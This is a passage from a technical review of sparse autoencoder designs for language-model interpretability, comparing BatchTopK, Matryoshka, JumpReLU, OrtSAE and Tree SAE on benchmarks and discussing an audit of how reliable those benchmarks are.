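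They also divided latents into quarters by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on a token. The table shows the average over all four quarters and the result for the most dominant quarter:

| Design | Place on the *SAEBench* frontier | All latents | Most dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1 | 65.9% | 61.5% |
| TopK | 2 | 63.1% | 59.2% |
| JumpReLU | 3 | 57.9% | 58.7% |
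| Gated | 4 | 59.5% | 60.8% |
| Matryoshka | 5 | 64.6% | 61.6% |
| p-anneal | 6 | 69.5% | 67.1% |
| ReLU | 7 | 61.3% | 60.5% |

The rank correlation between the frontier and the scores for all latents is about zero. The design with the best scores, p-anneal, was next to last on the frontier, and Matryoshka was no better than BatchTopK. But the comparison isn't well controlled, because L0 differed between designs. Zhang and Wang say their default settings gave Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders a high L0, which may have lowered those designs' scores.

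Across all the autoencoders, the most dominant latents scored 61.8% and the others 64.1%. The gap is small, but it is consistent with the Google DeepMind team's finding that latents that fire often are harder to interpret.

A test of consistency was more favorable to the designs that reconstruct best. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize features that recur across training runs, compares the same seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It matches the latents of two autoencoders that differ only in their random seed and averages the similarity of the matched directions. TopK, second on the frontier, had the highest similarity. JumpReLU did much better than it had on Pythia-160M but still scored below TopK.

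If latents correspond to real features, two training runs should find many of the same ones, so high consistency between runs is a good sign. It isn't proof, because both runs can converge on the same wrong latents. In the toy models of hedging, for example, the lowest error came from particular mixtures of features, and repeated training would tend to find those mixtures again.

### The audit: how much do scores vary by chance?

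*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) applied three checks to the benchmark's six general measures of quality: its original probing test, a newer probing test called sae-probes, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability and RAVEL. It did not check absorption or unlearning.

One check measured repeat noise. Chanin ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on a single Gemma Scope autoencoder with 65,000 latents. The autoencoder stayed the same, so any variation came from the test. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he worked out how far apart two autoencoders must be, with one run each, for the gap to be reliable at the 95% level:

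$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because both scores are noisy. The factor 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
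| Original probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The sae-probes test uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses each probe's settings using held-out data. With one latent, the smallest difference it can detect is about one-ninth of the smallest the original test can detect. At the other extreme, TPP's smallest reliable difference was about 0.063, which is larger than its average score of 0.045. Both TPP figures are for 20 latents zeroed, the setting behind the benchmark's main results.

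RAVEL's score has low noise even though it averages two noisy parts. The success of the intended edit had a standard deviation of 0.019 and the preservation of other facts had one of 0.018, but their average varied by only 0.001, so the two parts must vary in opposite directions. This is probably because each run selects a slightly different set of latents to edit, and a more aggressive selection changes the intended fact more often but also disturbs more of the other facts.

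These thresholds cover only noise in the tests, but training the same design again with a different random seed also changes its scores. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results for five training seeds on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 50 million tokens of activations rescaled to vary equally in every direction. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.004 on the 113 probing tasks with one latent and 0.009 on RAVEL. If ordinary training varies as much, Chanin's formula gives smallest reliable differences of about 0.016 and 0.035 between two autoencoders trained once each. The RAVEL figure is roughly nine times the threshold for repeat noise alone.

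### The audit: do scores improve with training?

Chanin next checked whether scores rise as an autoencoder trains. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 50 or 100, for 1.5 billion tokens each. Both probing tests, automated interpretability and RAVEL improved during training. TPP fell in all four autoencoders when the test zeroed 50 or more latents. SCR fell in both BatchTopK autoencoders even with ten latents zeroed.

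*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), which introduced SCR and TPP, found the opposite trend. With up to 50 latents zeroed, TPP scores rose during training on average. TPP also clearly separated TopK and JumpReLU from ReLU. The two results may be compatible, since the score could rise quickly and then slowly decline. In the 2024 experiments, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders reached 80% of their final score in the first tenth of training, while Chanin's trends leave out the first 100 million tokens.

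This check only works if more training produces better features, which is doubtful for autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues noted in their 2024 release that absorption increases with training time, so a falling SCR score could reflect a decline in quality. That would fit with SCR at ten latents falling only for BatchTopK, since Matryoshka largely prevents absorption. But TPP fell in all four autoencoders, which is harder to explain this way.

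To see whether the tests can separate similar autoencoders, Chanin trained four versions of Matryoshka, each with three random seeds. The versions used one, two, three or four inner levels in each training step. Only seven of the 34 scores he tracked clearly distinguished the versions. Four were core measures related to reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL, sae-probes with one latent, and sae-probes with five. On the original probing test with one latent, and on SCR with ten, a different version scored best with each seed.

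Different versions were best on different stable scores. The version with one inner level reconstructed best, but the version with two was best on sae-probes with five latents. The versions are very similar, so the difference is small, but it appeared with all three seeds and on the most reliable probing test.

The tests also agreed much less about similar autoencoders than about dissimilar ones. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, but 0.08 for the four Matryoshka versions. The choice between two small changes to a design could easily depend on the test used.

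### The audit: do scores track known features?

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin adapted probing, SCR and TPP, the tests that work without real text, to the SynthSAEBench-16k data. He applied them to 35 autoencoders of five designs and compared the scores with how closely each autoencoder's decoder directions matched the true features.

Probing tracked the quality of the directions well. With one latent, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 for features common enough to have a latent. The main weakness of probing was that scores bunched at the top of the scale. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder detected these features with over 99% accuracy, although the average match between directions and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

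TPP had a correlation of −0.03 when the test zeroed ten latents. As a control, Chanin also ran the test on rare features that he assumed had no latents of their own, and the correlation was unexpectedly higher, at 0.42. He suspects that TPP responds to the mixing of represented and unrepresented features.

Karvonen and colleagues had found another anomaly in TPP, where autoencoders they trained on a randomly initialized copy of Pythia-1B scored higher than ones trained on the real model. They cautioned that the test is meant for comparing autoencoders on the same model, and that probes on the random copy start from a lower accuracy.

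SCR's correlation depended on how many latents the test zeroed. It was 0.65 with ten latents, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. Chanin also built an autoencoder whose latents exactly matched the 4,096 most frequent features. With ten latents zeroed, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

The number of latents zeroed may explain this result. A perfect dictionary needs only one latent for a concept, so zeroing ten removes at least nine others, some of which may help to detect the concept that the probe should keep. If a poor dictionary spreads the unwanted concept over ten latents, ten is the right number to zero. The problem would get worse with 100 or 500 latents, and the correlations do get worse at those numbers.

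The correlation for SCR with ten latents also changed from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin altered how often the synthetic features occur or how much their strengths vary. Each altered version had only five trained autoencoders, so the exact figures are uncertain. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

### Matryoshka's five leads after the audit

Two of Matryoshka's five leads are on SCR and TPP, one is on absorption, and two are on probing and RAVEL.

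The SCR lead is probably too large to be noise. With 20 latents zeroed, the Gemma Scope autoencoder in the audit scored 0.263. A lead of 30% to 40% over that score would be 0.08 to 0.10, about three times the smallest reliable difference. But a higher score may not mean better features. SCR still tracked the true directions at this setting on the main synthetic data, so the lead is some evidence of better features, but it is weak evidence because a perfect autoencoder can score lower than a flawed one. The TPP lead is weaker evidence still, because TPP is so noisy at the same setting.

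The audit did not cover the absorption test, but the lead on that test is so large that chance probably doesn't explain it. The more serious limitation is that the test covers only first letters.

Karvonen and colleagues' paper counts probing among Matryoshka's five wins, but their summary calls Matryoshka only "near best" on it. They do not give the size of the lead, and they say that probing scores fall within a narrow range and barely separate the designs. They used the original test, for which the smallest reliable difference is 0.035. The Gemma Scope autoencoder scored 0.722 with one latent, and a probe on a single number from the activation, without an autoencoder, scores about 0.65, so a lead of 0.035 would be about half of the autoencoder's gain.

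A single comparison is thus unlikely to establish the probing lead, but repeated ones make it more credible. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Matryoshka beat BatchTopK at all five L0 values, which would happen one time in 32 if each comparison were a coin toss. Matryoshka also won in Chanin and colleagues' runs with five seeds. By the audit's formula, averaging five runs per design would lower the smallest reliable difference to about 0.013 if the test were the only source of noise. Matryoshka therefore probably has a small probing advantage over BatchTopK, but an advantage over all six other designs is less certain.

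Repeat noise is much less of a problem for RAVEL, where a lead of 0.004 would exceed it. Karvonen and colleagues don't state the size of this lead either. They trained the autoencoders they compared only once per setting, so the relevant threshold may be closer to 0.035, the estimate that includes variation between training runs. The reversal between TopK and JumpReLU from layer 12 to layer 14 involved gaps of 0.01 and 0.02, so a gap of that size on one layer isn't enough to rank two designs in general. Even the best autoencoders probably have a lot of room to improve, since a supervised method scored 0.87 on the same test.

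Probing scores also depend much less on decoder directions than RAVEL scores do. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope autoencoder so that each latent had the wrong one. Probing accuracy with five latents barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, but RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A higher probing score is therefore evidence that latents fire at more useful times, but only a higher RAVEL score is also evidence about their directions. Hedging, the main fault of the Matryoshka design, mainly damages directions, so probing could miss much of it.

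On synthetic data, Matryoshka came first in the study by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso but last in the runs by Korznikov and colleagues, so these results don't settle the question.

Supervised probes trained directly on activations still detect known concepts better than probes on autoencoder latents, so Matryoshka autoencoders would not be the best tool for this task even if they did much better than other autoencoders on probing tests.

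## Can a design improve reconstruction and feature quality together?

A new design can improve both reconstruction and feature quality over an older one, as BatchTopK did over the original ReLU design. It is harder to combine the low absorption of a Matryoshka autoencoder with the reconstruction of a BatchTopK one. OrtSAE, which penalizes similar decoder directions, reconstructs almost as well as BatchTopK but achieves only about 60% of Matryoshka's reduction in absorption. Tree SAE, which ties specific latents to general ones, reconstructs better than both TopK and Matryoshka and has about as little absorption as Matryoshka. However, the evidence for it comes from one small model, and its training settings may explain part of its lead in reconstruction.

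### When the trade is forced

For a given kind of encoder, width and L0, if the autoencoder with the lowest squared error has latents that don't match the true features, then an autoencoder whose latents do match them must have a higher error. The theorems in *Sparse but Wrong* describe this situation when some inputs contain more features than the number of latents that may fire.

Real designs have more room to improve both reconstruction and feature quality than this suggests. Trained autoencoders don't reach the lowest possible error, so better training could improve both. A design can also change the encoder, which changes the lowest error the autoencoder can reach. And even if improving the features must worsen reconstruction, one design may worsen it much less than another for the same improvement.

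### OrtSAE: keeping decoder directions apart

Absorption and merging both produce latents with overlapping decoder directions. If the latent for "short" has absorbed the direction of "starts with S", the cosine similarity between the two latents' directions is 0.71 in the idealized case. Two composite latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a similarity of 0.5. OrtSAE adds a penalty on such overlaps to the loss of a BatchTopK autoencoder:

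$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\max_{j \in C(i),\; j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

$C(i)$ is the group of latents that includes latent $i$. Comparing all pairs among 65,536 latents would take too much compute, so each training step divides them at random into eight groups of 8,192 and compares latents only within a group. Two overlapping latents are in the same group about once every eight steps. Negative similarities don't add to the penalty, so it doesn't affect the pairs of opposed latents that are common among dense latents.

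Korznikov and colleagues trained OrtSAE, BatchTopK, ReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders with the same width, the same 500 million tokens in the same order, and matching L0 values. At an L0 of 70, the results on layer 20 of two language models were:

| Model | Design | Variance explained | Absorption | Composition rate | Spurious correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.784 | 0.371 | 0.527 | 0.144 |
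| | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.490 | 0.308 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.349 | 0.385 |
| | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.340 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3-8B | ReLU | 0.704 | 0.490 | 0.413 | 0.060 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.148 | 0.461 | 0.103 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.022 | 0.323 | 0.191 |
| | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.070 | 0.316 | 0.151 |

On both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE explains 0.007 less of the variance than BatchTopK and has less than half the absorption. Matryoshka reduces absorption further, but explains 0.032 less of the variance than BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B and 0.047 less on Llama-3-8B. OrtSAE achieves about 60% of Matryoshka's reduction in absorption while losing between a seventh and a fifth as much explained variance. The Matryoshka autoencoders used the standard loss, so these results don't show how OrtSAE compares with Matryoshka autoencoders whose levels are reweighted.

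OrtSAE lowers the composition rate, the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-autoencoder can explain. This is weak evidence of better features, because OrtSAE's penalty directly optimizes something close to that rate.

The absorption score is more independent, because it uses first-letter labels that aren't used in training. But accidental overlaps between decoder directions can raise the score, so OrtSAE's penalty could lower it somewhat without making the general latent fire on any of the tokens it misses. Measuring the general latent's recall directly would show whether it fires on more of them.

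OrtSAE differs little from other designs on the tests least related to its penalty. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it was about level with BatchTopK and Matryoshka on sparse probing, RAVEL and automated interpretability. On layer 20, it beat BatchTopK on spurious correlation removal by 0.014, a difference small enough to be noise.

In one example of the change the researchers hoped for, a BatchTopK latent that fires only on the word "Queen" has almost the same direction as a weighted sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. OrtSAE appears to have undone absorption here, but the language model's own direction for "Queen" may overlap with royalty, as with Einstein and physics.

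### Tree SAE: letting a latent fire only with its parent

A Matryoshka autoencoder encourages general latents to keep firing alongside specific ones, but nothing records which latents belong together. *Tree SAE*, published in May 2026, builds these relations into the encoder. It arranges the latents in two or four levels and assigns each latent below the top level a parent in some earlier level, or no parent at all. A latent with a parent can fire only when its parent fires:

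$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if latent } i \text{ has no parent or its parent fires} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss adds up the squared errors of the nested reconstructions, as in Matryoshka.

This rule prevents absorption between a parent and its child. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", the latent for "short" can fire only when the latent for "starts with S" also fires, so the autoencoder can't activate fewer latents by using the child in place of the parent. Absorption is still possible if the latent for "short" has a different parent or none.

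The rule also makes the encoder more powerful in one respect. In a TopK autoencoder, interference from other features can push a latent for "Monday" into the top $k$ on a text unrelated to time. A Tree autoencoder can block that false firing if the "Monday" latent's parent is a latent for time words. This may help explain how Tree autoencoders can reconstruct better than TopK despite their extra constraints.

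The tree isn't given in advance, so the autoencoder has to find suitable parents during training. Each parent has a capacity, which is the total loss on the tokens where it fires. A high capacity suggests that the parent needs more children, either because it fires often or because the autoencoder reconstructs those tokens badly. The procedure assigns children one at a time, each to the parent that would have the highest capacity per child after receiving it. Suppose parents A and B have capacities of 12 and 5, and there are three children to place. The first two go to A (12 against 5, then 6 against 5), and the third goes to B (5 against 4). Every few thousand steps, the procedure moves dead latents to parents that have too few children. In a test with four levels, this brought the share of dead latents close to zero, whereas 8% of the latents in one level were dead without it.

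### How Tree SAE compares

The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, a width of 24,576, 500 million tokens and L0 values from 32 to 80. The researchers also set the number of active latents in each level to match what Matryoshka had settled on. The results were:

| Test | Tree | Matryoshka | TopK | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Second | Behind Tree | Behind Tree | Best |
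| Absorption and splitting | Low | Low | Higher | Highest |
| Similarity of nearest decoder directions | Slightly above Matryoshka | Lowest | Higher | Highest |
| Automated interpretability | Level with Matryoshka | Level with Tree | Slightly lower at an L0 of 80 | Lowest |
| Valid parent–child pairs | Most | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |

Matching pursuit again has the best reconstruction and the worst latents, whereas Tree improves on TopK in both. Taken at face value, the Tree result is the best evidence that better reconstruction doesn't require worse features.

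The Tree, Matryoshka and TopK autoencoders had the same L0, width and data, but differed in their use of the auxiliary loss for dead latents. Matryoshka and TopK used the standard loss. The Tree autoencoders used it only in the first level, because this improved reconstruction, though it also left more latents dead. *Tree SAE* lists the high number of dead latents as a limitation. Some of the Tree autoencoders' lead in reconstruction may therefore come from this choice and not from the tree. Training Matryoshka with an equally light auxiliary loss would show how large this effect is.

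The absorption result also needs checking on a larger model, because GPT-2 small is about the size of Pythia-160m, on which *SAEBench*'s absorption test behaved oddly. With about 6,000 latents, Tree had less splitting, absorption and overlap between directions than Matryoshka, but with about 49,000 the two designs were roughly equal. The comparison left out sparse probing and RAVEL, the more reliable tests of whether latents fire at useful times and have useful directions.

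The count of valid parent–child pairs is the measure on which Tree leads most clearly, but it is also the one that the design most directly optimizes. Earlier work had treated one latent as another's parent if it fired on nearly all the tokens where the other fired. *Tree SAE* shows that this is too lenient. In one autoencoder, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did, so the political latent counted as its child. The stricter test adds a condition on directions. If $d_c^*$ is the direction that a probe finds for the child's concept, and $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder directions of the parent and child, the score is

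$$\min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_p,\; d_c^* \cdot d_c\big)$$

In the experiments, a pair passed if both decoder directions were among the five most similar to $d_c^*$ in the whole autoencoder.

The firing rule guarantees that children fire only with their parents, and *Tree SAE* proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the nested loss pushes the parent's direction toward the child's concept. Tree should therefore do well on this test even if its latents are no better in other ways. *Tree SAE* partly addresses this by also searching for pairs without using the tree, and Tree still had the most valid pairs. But its latents were trained with a loss that favors such pairs.

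Hedging may even improve the score on this test. Suppose the direction for "short" in the activations is $(g + s)/\sqrt{2}$, where $g$ is "starts with S" and $s$ is the word itself. A parent with exactly the right direction, $g$, has a similarity of 0.71 to the direction for "short". A parent that includes some of the child's direction, $g + 0.11s$, has a similarity of 0.78 and is more likely to be in the top five. In the proof, the loss is lowest if the parent represents the child's concept entirely, which a real parent can't do for several different children.

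An earlier design already combined ideas found in Tree SAE and OrtSAE. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalizes the reconstruction error from using only the top-level latents, as Matryoshka does, and pushes each top-level latent's encoder weights to be at right angles to the others' decoder directions. The orthogonality penalty was meant to avoid several latents for the same concept, such as "dog", and it also greatly reduced the number of dead latents.

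### Anthropic's recipe for JumpReLU

Better training might also improve features without a new kind of latent. In January 2025, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, described how Anthropic trains JumpReLU autoencoders. The encoder is the same as Google DeepMind's, with one threshold $\theta_i$ per latent, but the loss is different:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(4 z_i \lVert d_i \rVert\big) + \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - u_i)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

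Here $u_i$ is the pre-activation, $z_i$ is the latent's value after thresholding, and $\lVert d_i \rVert$ is the length of its decoder direction, which training no longer holds at 1. Including the length removes any benefit from shrinking a latent's value and lengthening its decoder direction to compensate.

The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. For a decoder direction of length 1, the penalties on a single firing, before weighting, are:

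| Value of the latent | L1 | L0 | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The tanh penalty for strong activations is almost the same as an L0 penalty, so it hardly shrinks them. The penalty for weak activations is smaller but rises steeply with their size, so training directly pushes them lower.

The last term revives latents that rarely fire by pushing up a latent's pre-activation whenever it is below the latent's threshold. Most latents are off on nearly every token, so this push applies almost all the time and $\lambda_P$ has to be tiny. Conerly and colleagues set it to 0.000003, compared with 10 to 20 for $\lambda_S$.

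Third, the artificial slope at the threshold now adjusts all the parameters, not just the thresholds, so the encoder weights also learn to avoid marginal firings.

Conerly and colleagues said they hadn't extensively tested these choices separately, so their post doesn't show which ones matter. *Sparse but Wrong* later used the recipe in its toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. A wide range of penalties produced an L0 close to 11, although the loss didn't specify that number.

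This may be because the toy features are perpendicular and have strengths close to 1. Once each latent matches one feature, turning off a correct firing adds about 1 to the squared error, while a false firing doesn't reduce the error. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each firing, the best L0 is therefore 11 for any $\lambda$ between 0 and about 1. Feature strengths in a language model probably vary much more, so each increase in $\lambda$ would remove more weak firings, and L0 might not settle at a particular value.

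The recipe also starts with L0 above its final value and lowers it during training. At the start, about 10,000 latents fire on each activation, and the sparsity penalty grows from zero throughout training. In the toy experiments, starting with L0 too high did less lasting damage than starting with it too low.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 1 billion training tokens, JumpReLU autoencoders trained this way did much better than BatchTopK ones on sparse probing with 16 latents at high L0, and about the same at low L0. The recipe doesn't optimize probing accuracy, so probing is a fair test in that respect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect JumpReLU does better because each latent has its own threshold instead of sharing one.

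The result doesn't show that the recipe also improves reconstruction, and the recipe's benefit appears mainly at L0 values higher than people normally use. Synthetic data provides little evidence for that benefit. On SynthSAEBench-16k, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found JumpReLU and BatchTopK about equal, but they tested L0 values only up to 45, not far above the true L0 of 34. They also adjusted JumpReLU's penalty automatically to reach each chosen L0, which would prevent JumpReLU from settling at an L0 on its own.

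In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues raised L0 to 100, about three times the true value, on the same data. The two designs were still almost equal in reconstruction and feature recovery.

### What Google DeepMind chose for Gemma Scope 2

For Gemma Scope 2, its autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind combined JumpReLU and the frequency penalty with a version of the Matryoshka loss. It kept its own method for training the thresholds and did not adopt Anthropic's tanh penalty.

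McDougall and colleagues chose JumpReLU because they consider its frontier slightly better than those of other designs, and because its trainable thresholds let a penalty act directly on each latent's firing rate. With a strong version of that penalty, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites the Matryoshka loss's documented effect on absorption as the reason for using it, and the company's *Gemma Scope* page adds that the loss helps the autoencoders "detect more useful concepts".

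The use of a Matryoshka loss and a frequency penalty shows that the researchers behind JumpReLU were willing to give up some reconstruction for fewer dense latents and less absorption. It is weaker evidence that the combination works, because McDougall and colleagues' evaluation covers the sparsity-reconstruction frontier, firing rates and automated interpretability but doesn't compare autoencoders trained with and without the Matryoshka loss. The absence of dense latents is also weak evidence, because the frequency penalty directly optimizes for it. McDougall and colleagues say there is no consensus on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality, and they list whether Matryoshka training resolves feature splitting as an open question.

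They found that on Gemma 3 1B, a higher L0 and a greater width improved reconstruction without much effect on automated interpretability. If that holds for other measures of feature quality, users could get better reconstruction by allowing more latents to fire, though they would have more of them to read. However, the announcement recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 and a width of about 262,000 for most purposes. Absorption and merging are most likely in a wide dictionary with a tight limit on L0, so these autoencoders depend heavily on the Matryoshka loss to prevent them.
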